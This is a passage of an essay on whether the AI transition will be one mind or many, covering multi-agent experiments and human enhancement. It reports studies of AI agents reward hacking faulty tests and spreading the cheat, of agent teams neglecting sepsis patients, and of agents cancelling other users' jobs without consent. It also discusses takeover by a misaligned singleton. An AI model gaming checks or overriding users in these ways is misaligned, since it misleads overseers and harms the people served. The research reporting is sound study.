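A world with many AIs is safer from a single tyrant, but competition among them may favour those that share less with people. Suppose two kinds of AI start with equal resources. The first reinvests all its gains and doubles each year, while the second gives a tenth of its gains to people and grows by 90%. After 45 years, the first is ten times larger. If the second gave away only 1% of its gains, reaching the same gap would take about 460 years.

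Millidge worries about this kind of selection and about drift, in which AIs that begin with good values gradually change them as they learn from one another. Bostrom fears that competition could eliminate much of what people care about. Music, humour and play survived human evolution partly because they helped the young learn or helped adults show off their qualities. AIs could instead copy skills directly and let auditors inspect their code, and they might work without pause to improve "the eighth decimal place" of some measure of output.

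Selection is less of a threat when AIs profit from serving people, as they do when people are their customers. A tax on every AI would also remove the competitive disadvantage of the generous ones. But people need money of their own to be customers, and the tax needs an authority that can collect it from the strongest AI. Such an authority would be much like a singleton, or a treaty with the same powers.

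The best argument for many powers is that they allow second tries. If the first powerful AI has bad values, people can learn from its faults and build the next one differently, unless it has become a singleton that nobody can replace. Millidge doubts that safety researchers in 2015 could have made GPT-4 behave well without having seen such a system, yet after a few years of trial and error with earlier models, developers had methods that worked reasonably well. Bostrom makes a similar point about countries. When one state ruins itself, its people can leave, its neighbours can set an example and better ideas can come in from abroad. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because there would be nowhere outside its control.

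A second try doesn't help much if the first mistake is fatal. Millidge compares rogue AIs to criminals, whom a society can contain as long as most people cooperate and attack isn't much easier than defence. But if one rogue system could do irreparable damage, as in what Bostrom calls a vulnerable world, having more developers creates more chances for that to happen. Competition also corrects only the faults that make a system less competitive. It will soon replace a chatbot that insults its users, but developers may copy an AI that wins market share by manipulating them.

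People who work on AI safety can't avoid this choice by making takeover harder for everyone. Secure laboratories and strong cyberdefences would stop a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with what people want, from disabling its rivals. But Millidge points out that they would also stop a well-meaning AI from disabling misaligned ones, which makes a benign singleton less likely. He also concludes that someone who expects any singleton to be bad has a reason to race, even with no hope of winning, because staying close behind the leader leaves it less time to take control.

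## Whether advanced intelligence is one mind or many

Good imagined the first ultraintelligent machine as a single device. By 2026, AI companies often put many agents to work on one job, and some researchers had concluded that the next leap in intelligence would come from groups. If they are right, the transition would also be plural in the number of minds that do the thinking, but one developer or government, or many, could control those minds.

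### The social theory of intelligence

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the picture of advanced intelligence as one titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence created a larger social unit that could think together, rather than upgrading individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved part of the thinking into institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

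Evans and colleagues see AI as the next step, because language models learn from the accumulated record of people communicating. An agent with a hard problem can already copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results, and its copies can do the same. They expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, so that intelligence grows the way a city does.

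Individual human brains must have mattered as well as social organisation, since chimpanzees also live in groups but have never invented writing. People also had few alternatives to social growth. A king who wanted more accounting done could not enlarge or duplicate a scribe's brain, so he had to recruit and organise more scribes. An AI developer can organise its agents better, but it can also train a better model. The past is therefore good evidence that organisation multiplies intelligence, but weak evidence that organisation will matter more than the quality of each mind.

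The theory also leads to a proposal about safety. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents and propose "institutional alignment", which relies on roles and procedures more than on the character of each agent. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury should do, whoever fills those roles. Governments would also need AIs that check other AIs. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software, and a court's AI might review the executive branch's risk assessments.

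### Voices inside one model

Evans and colleagues think that even a single reasoning model works as a group, and they cite an experiment that two of them worked on. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models not trained for reasoning. Another AI then counted the passages in the written reasoning that resembled conversation. After adjusting for length, R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than that of DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning relative, to contain a question followed by an answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint.

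To test whether this style helps, Kim and colleagues altered the activity inside a small model distilled from R1, with 8 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the feature the other way, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

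They also trained two models of about 3 billion parameters by rewarding correct answers and the right format. They tracked the style of reasoning in one model, and it became more conversational even though they didn't reward that. Models first trained on worked solutions written as dialogues learned faster than those first trained on monologue solutions to the same problems. After 40 training steps, one model solved 38% of the puzzles when it had started with dialogues and 28% when it had started with monologues. After 150 steps, the other model solved 40% and 18%, respectively.

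A model can reason usefully in several voices without having several minds. Every voice comes from the same weights, and another AI divided the text into voices. Most of the effect also seems to come from surprise in particular. When Kim and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen conversational features, accuracy rose only about four points more than it did for randomly chosen features of other kinds. A model that keeps writing "Oh!" may simply be more likely to notice its mistakes, and the altered model did check its work about six more times per problem. But they estimate that checking and similar habits explain only a little over a fifth of the gain.

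Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion. Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure causally accounts for the advantage of frontier reasoning models, which is more than the experiment can support. The causal tests used small models, mostly on a single arithmetic game, and the evidence for large models is only a statistical association.

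### What diversity adds

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) also expect groups of models to outperform single models, but they would not count the inner voices of one model as a group. They point out that a model criticising its own work has the same gaps in its knowledge as when it did the work. They also exclude the "mixture of experts" design, which sends each piece of text through a few of a model's specialised parts, because developers train all the parts together towards one goal. They want teams of models that differ in training data and basic design, so that the models make different mistakes.

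They expect three benefits from such teams. A varied team searches more widely. It can be both cautious and adventurous, because different members can do each job. It also takes longer to settle on a wrong answer. For decades, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and one influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept the bacterial theory alive until it proved correct. Singer and Garzino Demo support this last point with work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, whose models of scientific communities suggest that researchers who share every early result can all abandon a good theory too soon.

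They base their claim that wide search helps on a theorem that the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Suppose, for example, that a problem has four possible solutions, A, B, C and D, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Each solver starts from one solution and moves to better ones until stuck.

| Starting point | Solver P ends at | Solver Q ends at |
|---|---|---|
| A | D | A |
| B | D | B |
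| C | C | D |
| D | D | D |

P averages 3.75 points and Q averages 2.75. Two copies of P still average 3.75, because both get stuck at C. P and Q together always reach D, so they score higher than two copies of P, even though Q is weaker than P alone.

Hong and Page generalised this. They assume that the problem has one best solution, that no solver finds it from every starting point, and that for every other solution the population contains some solver who can improve on it. They also assume that one type of solver is the best on average. If solvers are drawn at random, then with probability one there are numbers N and N₁, with N₁ smaller than N, such that a group of N₁ random solvers outperforms a group of the N₁ best solvers out of N. This is because copies of the single best solver take all the top places in a large enough pool, and a group of copies does no better than one of them alone.

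The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that this theorem has very little content. Hong and Page assume that the best solver sometimes gets stuck and that somebody can always help, so it is no surprise that a group containing the helpers beats a group of clones. Thompson also found that the computer simulation they published with the theorem had no connection to it. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends the theorem and calls most of these criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, but finds value in Thompson's discussion of how much depends on choosing solvers at random.

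Thompson is right that the theorem's result depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Assuming clones is odd for human experts, since the world's twenty best chemists are not identical, but normal for AI. A company that runs twenty copies of its best model has a team very like the losing one in the theorem, apart from some randomness in what each copy writes. The assumption about helpers is more doubtful. If Q also got stuck at C, it would add nothing to P, however differently it behaved elsewhere. Models from different developers learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they may well get stuck in the same places.

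### General intelligence as a patchwork

Specialisation is another reason to expect many agents. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many AI services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) build on his work in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They ask what happens if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, first appears in a network of agents that can each do only some of those tasks.

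Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, give the example of a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses trends by writing code, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. None of them could have produced the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues think economics favours this arrangement because the best model is too expensive for most tasks. Businesses therefore choose cheaper models that are good enough, and software directs each job to a suitable one.

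Such a "patchwork AGI" might have no clear date of arrival. It could grow as agents gained skills, or appear suddenly when somebody introduced better software for dividing work among them. Testing each agent separately would miss it, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can. They also want agents to trade in markets separated from the open internet and from real financial systems, and people to check what comes out.

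The argument depends partly on single models having large gaps in their abilities, but those gaps have been shrinking. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that most models could not finish software tasks that take a person three hours. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing some longer research tasks. The argument from cost is stronger, since a cheap model will be good enough for many jobs however capable the best one becomes. But a single company can sell both cheap and expensive models, along with the software that chooses between them.

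### What copying and close contact add

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that a crowd may be much less capable than its combined brainpower suggests. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against a World Team. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and five strong players advised them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. By Yudkowsky's rough count, the voters together had about 10^18 synapses (connections between brain cells) and Kasparov had 10^14.

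The World Team played far better than its best individual members could have, but its members could exchange only words. An AI that had analysed a position could plausibly copy its state of mind to a hundred others, which would each examine a variation, and the best player among them could plausibly give the rest the same skill.

Yudkowsky later added a correction saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World Team's forums during the game, so he could see his opponents' thinking while they could not see his. Yudkowsky says this substantially weakens the evidence. The example still illustrates how communication limits a crowd, but it can't show how much of Kasparov's success came from one mind doing all the thinking.

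Yudkowsky also thought that science gains surprisingly little from additional scientists. He blamed this mostly on human institutions, though he admitted that the sociology of science was not his field. If he is right, AI groups might grow much more efficiently than human ones. Tomašev and colleagues agree that copies of one model have advantages over human teams. The copies can communicate very quickly and are less likely to have conflicting aims. One coordinator can also deal with each copy directly instead of through layers of managers.

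However, copies of a model can achieve less as a group when they all make the same sensible choice than when their choices vary. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services, A, which could complete six jobs, and B, which could complete two. The agents received identical prompts and could not see one another's choices. After they learned that A had recently worked, all nine chose A in all 24 runs with Anthropic's small Haiku model, so six jobs succeeded in each run and B went unused. If each agent had instead chosen A with 75% probability and B otherwise, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

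### Experiments on groups of agents

Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI teams to avoid most of the friction of human teams, with coordination overhead that is "manageable, often negligible". Experiments from 2026 give reasons to doubt this. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of AI agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The groups were better at achieving business goals but worse at following the ethical rules their developers had set.

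Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to sacrifice for savings.

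In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model as the manager. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and at most about 5 points for two weaker models. But greater capability did not always widen the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

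Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage, though they explained the news results less well. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification together with one agent authorised to change anything that made the program unsafe.

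In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied the spread of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is marked. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

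Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. This may be because every cheat also showed agents a working way to pass the test.

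In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate test, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

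This was not true of every model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, agents that moved on to a second problem all followed the rules. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. They give some support to institutional alignment, since the rules for accepting work changed behaviour a great deal. But they also show that a faulty institution can make agents behave worse than they would alone.

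The agents in those studies shared a task. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each agent a different user to serve. They compared such teams with a single coordinator that served everybody, in 77 scenarios where people had to share something scarce. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings:

| What the users share | One coordinator | One agent per user | A remedy that worked |
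|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI jobs (value of work done, as a share of the maximum) | 64% | 30% | A lead agent who ranks jobs by value |
| A queue for approving software changes (same measure) | 92% | 81% | An agreed order of priority and a lead who drops the last item (97%) |
| A fully booked clinic (urgent patients seen on time and displaced patients rebooked) | 84% | 71% | Stricter instructions to every agent about booking (95%) |

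In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but it often placed the order before the message arrived.

Larger teams also left more of their members idle. When the number of users sharing a budget rose from four to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent. The GPT and Qwen models did this about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

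The coordinator had a large advantage because it received every request in one place and had no user of its own to favour. Outside an experiment, people would have to agree on such a coordinator and trust it with their plans. But separate agents do not always do worse. In the clinic, better instructions let the team outperform the coordinator while every patient kept a separate agent.

### Many agents, one owner

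Even if groups of agents turn out to be the best way to build intelligence, power will not necessarily be spread among many people. Paliskara and colleagues mention that a large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. All of those agents belonged to OpenAI. The owner of such a group can set its goals, read its messages, stop any member and replace the model that all of them run on. In a struggle for power, a million agents with one owner may therefore count as one actor, even though they are many minds in Evans's sense.

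Conversely, thousands of rival firms can run the same open-weight model for their own purposes, so that one kind of mind has many owners. Yudkowsky's argument about an intelligence explosion does not require a single mind, because his 2013 definition of the "agency" that improves itself includes well-coordinated groups. Evans and colleagues warn against policies aimed at a single giant mind that may never exist, but this does little to address the political worry, because a company could gain a decisive strategic advantage with many agents as well as with one.

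Ownership also matters for their idea that AIs should check one another. A labour department's AI is an independent auditor only if the department controls it. If the department and the company it audits rent their AI from the same developer, that developer has influence over both. Even if the developer is honest, the auditor may overlook mistakes that the company's AI made, for the reason Singer and Garzino Demo give about self-criticism. The markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose raise a similar problem, because somebody has to decide which agents may enter and what they may send out.

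Owning a group of agents does not guarantee control over it. The agents in Vaid's experiments broke a rule in their own instructions, and the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied neglected patients whom a single agent would have protected. But an owner can impose remedies such as hidden tests, a safety lead or a common order of priority without asking anyone's permission. When agents have different owners, those owners have to negotiate remedies or accept the rules of whoever runs the platform. In the shared-budget experiment, Claude teams with a lead did better than leaderless ones at every team size. If that holds more widely, one person who owns a thousand agents will get more out of them than a thousand people who own one each.

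## Human enhancement technologies as separate transitions

All the minds in those experiments ran on computers. Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence instead enhance people, by linking them closely to machines or by improving their biology. If several routes worked, several technologies might each cause its own transition. How separate those transitions would be depends mostly on how fast each technology can build on its own results.

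### How long one cycle takes

Embryo selection means testing several embryos and choosing one for its genes, while gene editing changes the genes directly. Molecular manufacturing would build objects, including more manufacturing machines, by placing molecules precisely. Brain emulation would scan a brain in enough detail to run a working copy as software. Nobody has yet achieved molecular manufacturing or brain emulation.

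| Technology | What improves what | Time for one cycle | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, gene editing | More intelligent people do better genetics | About 25 years | Children have to grow up |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Recordings from users train better software | Months for software, years for new implants | Surgery, trials and the user's own brain |
| Life extension | One treatment keeps people alive for the next | Years to decades | Longer lives take a long time to observe |
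| Molecular manufacturing | Machines build more machines | Hours, in theory | Nobody has built the first one |
| Brain emulation | Emulated researchers improve emulation | Perhaps months, once it exists | Scanning and modelling a human brain |
| AI, for comparison | AI does AI research | Three to six months for a training run | Chips and experiments |

A child born from an embryo selected in 2027 might begin a research career in about 2052. At today's pace, an AI developer would complete 50 to 100 training runs in that time. Even with one run every six months, each improving its AI by only 2%, the AI would be 2.7 times better after 25 years.

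Iterated embryo selection would make each biological step much larger. Laboratory workers would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes Shulman and Bostrom, who expected the eggs and sperm to mature within six months. Five rounds would then take two and a half years instead of more than a century, but the resulting child would still need some 25 years to become a scientist. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells.

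Children whose genes are edited also have to grow up before the technology can produce enhanced adults. Intelligence is difficult to edit because thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect on it. An editor would have to work out which variants cause the effect and which merely tend to be inherited alongside those that do, then safely change many of the causal ones.

The loops in molecular manufacturing and brain emulation could run much faster. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a machine that copies itself in a thousand seconds, so that one machine becomes more than 68 billion in ten hours. Copying alone would not improve the machine's design, though. An emulated scientist could work on better designs and also be copied, so brain emulation would behave much like AI once it existed. But it is still a long way off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring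 map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring map also leaves out much of the information about each neuron's behaviour that an emulation would need.

### What choosing an embryo would gain

*SRG 4*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises his view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. The first step towards that would be much smaller. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated the gain when a couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) picks the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. The calculation needs only two numbers:

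expected gain = i(n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos. The factor i(n) is how many standard deviations above average the best of n embryos will typically be, which is 0.56 for two embryos and 1.54 for ten.

Shulman and Bostrom set σ at 7.5 points, so the best of ten embryos gains 11.5. The blog post calls this conservative because siblings' IQs vary by 7 to 11 points. But that variation includes differences that no genetic test could predict. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population. If additive genetic effects account for half of the variance, and half of that lies within families, then σ is 15 × √¼, or 7.5. This assumes a test that measures those effects perfectly.

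Real tests are much weaker. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) evaluated a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The study compared siblings because a score that works among strangers may partly reflect differences in upbringing. Among 4,642 British sibling pairs, a difference of one standard deviation in the score predicted a difference of 0.36 standard deviations on a short reasoning test. Adding 736 American pairs and correcting for the tests' unreliability raised the figure to 0.45.

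Siblings' scores vary only about 71% as much as strangers' scores, so the corrected figure gives a σ of about 4.8 points (15 × 0.45 × 0.71) and the uncorrected figure gives about 3.8.

| Assumed σ | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 (Shulman and Bostrom) | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 4.8 (2026 study, corrected) | 2.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| 3.8 (2026 study, uncorrected) | 2.1 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 |

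Even these figures are too high for most couples, because the chosen embryo may never become a baby. *PEStimate*, a 2026 model of embryo screening for disease, allows for this and finds that earlier work overestimated the benefits. The expected IQ gain shrinks too. If a couple has ten embryos, each with a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and tries them starting with the highest-scoring, the gain falls from 7.3 points to 5.3.

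*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that selecting among ten embryos would add at most about 6 points, and compares this with a difference of about 8 points between two tests of the same person. One family might therefore never notice the gain, but testing errors cancel out over a large population, so a higher average would remain.

The 2026 sibling study concerns a commercial score whose developers withheld the algorithm, so outsiders cannot check how well it predicts. The main sibling results come from people of European ancestry, and such scores usually predict less well in other groups. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer scores, found that the differences between a couple's embryos were usually modest and does not support using such screening on its own in routine care.

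Small IQ gains can matter if enough people have them. Raising everyone's IQ by 5 points would roughly double the share of people above 130, from 2.3% to 4.8%. But if only one child in 50 received those 5 points, the share would rise by 0.05 percentage points, and only after the children had grown up. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects of ordinary embryo selection over 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic. The 2026 evidence suggests that even this forecast was somewhat optimistic, unless iterated selection becomes possible.

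### Brain implants in 2026

Brain–computer interfaces are advancing faster than genetic enhancement, in part because people who are already alive can use them. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, places thin electrodes in the brain and uses software to turn their signals into computer commands. In November 2026, Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind meant to support an application to sell a device. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's earlier studies. People with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be eligible for the new trial. The company has not said how many people it will enrol or when the trial will finish.

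In March 2026 China's regulator approved a brain implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle for commercial use in some partially paralysed people. Bloomberg's *China approves first brain-computer interface product for commercial use* reports that Neuracle had tested the system, which moves a robotic glove, in 36 patients. The implant's sensors sit outside the brain's outermost membrane and pick up less detail than Neuralink's electrodes. Liu (2026), in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*, reports that the first commercial operation took place on 13 July, on a man who had injured his hands in a car accident ten years earlier.

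These devices do have a feedback loop. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes how Neuralink uses its recordings to improve the software that interprets brain signals. In one experiment, engineers adapted a model trained on one participant's signals to another participant, keeping 99% of it unchanged, and it worked better than the second participant's existing software. New users can therefore benefit from earlier users' data, and a company with many users can improve its software faster than one with few.

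But the loop improves the connection, not the person's thinking. According to company figures reported in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), several participants control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second. That is wonderful for someone who is paralysed, but it is about what an able-bodied person achieves with an ordinary mouse. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from devices outside the body, and the evidence so far supports this.

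### Countries on different paths

Laws may do more than biology to keep these technologies separate. In *Could more than one singularity happen at the same time?*, Searle expected genetic enhancement to meet more resistance in Europe, because of Nazi eugenics, and in the United States, because of its own eugenic past and Christian objections to selecting embryos. China seemed to have fewer objections. The many paralysed or injured veterans in the United States would give it a reason to permit implants. Japan, with its shrinking workforce and little enthusiasm for immigration, might concentrate on robots.

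Such differences could then reinforce themselves, as Searle noted. If a country made a breakthrough in AI while it still restricted genetic enhancement, then money, trained staff and political support would presumably go to AI. By the time the country lifted its restrictions, few people would have a reason to work on genetics.

Countries have since diverged, though almost in the opposite direction from Searle's examples. A Chinese court imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui in 2019 for his part in creating the first gene-edited babies, while American companies now sell embryo selection. Live Science (2026) finds no agreed standard for how accurate these companies' predictions must be, and little that compels them to be open about the science. China was the first country to approve a brain implant for sale. Bloomberg reports that China's latest five-year plan names the technology as one of six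 strategic industries of the future, and that the government has promised to set rules for reimbursing patients before products arrive. *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) describes a second Chinese implant that has entered a faster review.

This supports the claim that laws steer technologies, but does not yet support the claim that early success shuts out rivals. The United States and China, both leaders in AI, are developing brain implants. Neuralink has also opened trials in Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, and patients can travel to countries that allow procedures banned in their own.

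Cycle times are a bigger problem for Searle's scenario. A country that relied on genetic enhancement would wait 25 years for its first results and would have to avoid being overtaken by AI, at home or abroad, throughout. Separate paths would be more stable if AI progress stalled or if every leading country agreed to restrain it.

### AI as a common cause

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up nearly every other technology. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI's research capacity grows about 25-fold a year, because more efficient models let the same chips do ten times as much work and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold. If AI one day matched human research effort, the combined total would grow about 13-fold over the following year.

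MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To convey what that would be like, they imagine the events since 1925 happening ten times as fast. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People still need just as much sleep and learn no faster.

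If they are right, human enhancement would not be a separate transition in Searle's sense. Geneticists, neurosurgeons and chemists would all make their breakthroughs at about the same time, because the same AI had helped them all. Whoever controlled the best AI would also have an advantage in every other technology.

Progress can lag behind research effort, however. In the earlier example, fixed compute limited AI research to 5.7 times its old speed. If slow experiments hold back laboratories as much, a century of progress takes about 18 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress will be uneven, and expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

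A common cause, such as AI, can therefore produce effects many years apart. Molecular manufacturing and brain emulation might speed up the most, to the extent that researchers can solve the problems in those fields by calculation. AI could design a much better embryo test in a week, but children born after using the test would still take just as long to grow up.

### What rentosertib shows about the delay

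Rentosertib is a good test of how much AI shortens the wait for a medical treatment. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped identify the protein the drug blocks and design the molecule. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) says the company went from choosing the protein to nominating a drug for laboratory and animal testing in about 18 months. Mondaq's *Can Generative AI Help Us Live Longer?* notes that this normally takes years.

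The human trials have gone at the usual pace. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that an earlier trial gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the best dose and fell by 20 in those on the placebo. In September 2026 the first patient received a dose in the final trial, which is to treat 320 people at 47 Chinese hospitals for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) quotes the trial's lead investigator, who expects approval three to four years after it started if all goes well. This last stage would take as long even if AI had done the first 18 months of work in a single day.

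AI might still increase the number of new drugs without making any one of them arrive much sooner. Ten companies could run ten trials at once, and medicine would gain ten drugs in the time it now takes to gain one. But the trials would compete for patients, who are scarce when a disease is rare, and a trial that builds on another's results would still have to wait for them. Better predictions of which drugs will fail could save many years of wasted trials, and regulators could accept earlier signs of success than they do now.

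Life-extension researchers need quicker signs of success, because a trial that waited for people to live unusually long would take decades. Some use ageing clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as the proteins in the blood. Insilico applied six of them to 42 patients from the earlier trial, and all six indicated a lower age in those who took rentosertib. Inc. Russia reports reductions of about three to four years in the group with the clearest response, but only 21 of the 54 comparisons were statistically significant. The largest reduction in estimated age also came at a different dose from the largest improvement in the lungs.

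The patients were ill, so their blood may have looked younger only because their lungs were healing. A trial in healthy people could settle this, but Mondaq points out that regulators don't treat ageing as a diagnosable disease, which makes such a trial very hard to arrange. A government that wanted longer lives for its citizens, or for its leaders, could remove this legal obstacle much faster than anyone could shorten the trial itself.

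### Who gets enhanced, and on whose terms

An obvious political worry is that rich people will buy enhancements first and use the advantage to stay ahead. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has replied that valuable technologies often become cheap and spread widely, as mobile phones did. He adds that governments have reason to speed this up, since more productive citizens benefit everybody, and that they already subsidise education and vaccination for that reason. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* reviews a related argument that cognitive enhancement could make society fairer if people with the lowest abilities received it.

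Buchanan's reply works better for some technologies than for others. Healthy people already take drugs such as Ritalin and modafinil to concentrate. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy*, a 2026 paper, cites surveys in which between 2% and 45.6% of people did so. An adult who can't afford a drug or an implant today can buy it when the price falls, but embryo selection has to happen before a person is born. If poorer families got access to it 20 years after richer ones, everyone born to them in those 20 years would have missed the chance for life.

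At present, though, the advantage is small. In the 2026 sibling study, one standard deviation on the genetic score predicted only about a tenth of a standard deviation in family income. Choosing the best of ten embryos would raise the score by about one standard deviation. A rich family can probably do more for a child's income with schools, connections and an inheritance.

Transhumanists disagree about who should ensure that enhancements spread. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (Thomas, 2024) distinguishes a libertarian wing, often associated with Silicon Valley, from a techno-progressive wing whose best-known figure is the sociologist James Hughes. Libertarian transhumanists stress the right of individuals to alter their own bodies or refuse alteration, which they call morphological freedom. The philosopher Max More, who helped found the modern movement, comes from this tradition.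 Hughes wants public policy to make enhancement safe and available to everyone, much as social democrats want public health care.

Each wing worries about one kind of power and rather neglects another. Hughes's programme needs a state strong enough to pay for enhancements and regulate them, and such a state could also decide who receives them. The libertarian programme keeps the state out, but an implant needs software, repairs and spare parts, so its user still depends on the company that makes it. When the American company Second Sight ran into financial trouble, it stopped supporting its artificial retinas, leaving more than 350 people with ageing implants that nobody else could maintain. Thomas complains more generally that transhumanists discuss enhancement in the abstract and give too little attention to the capitalist economy in which companies would develop it.

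Searle thought it fortunate that believers in the singularity were mostly libertarians with little interest in state power. He feared what might happen if the movement took hold in a country without libertarian traditions and allied itself with the government.

### Rulers who do not age

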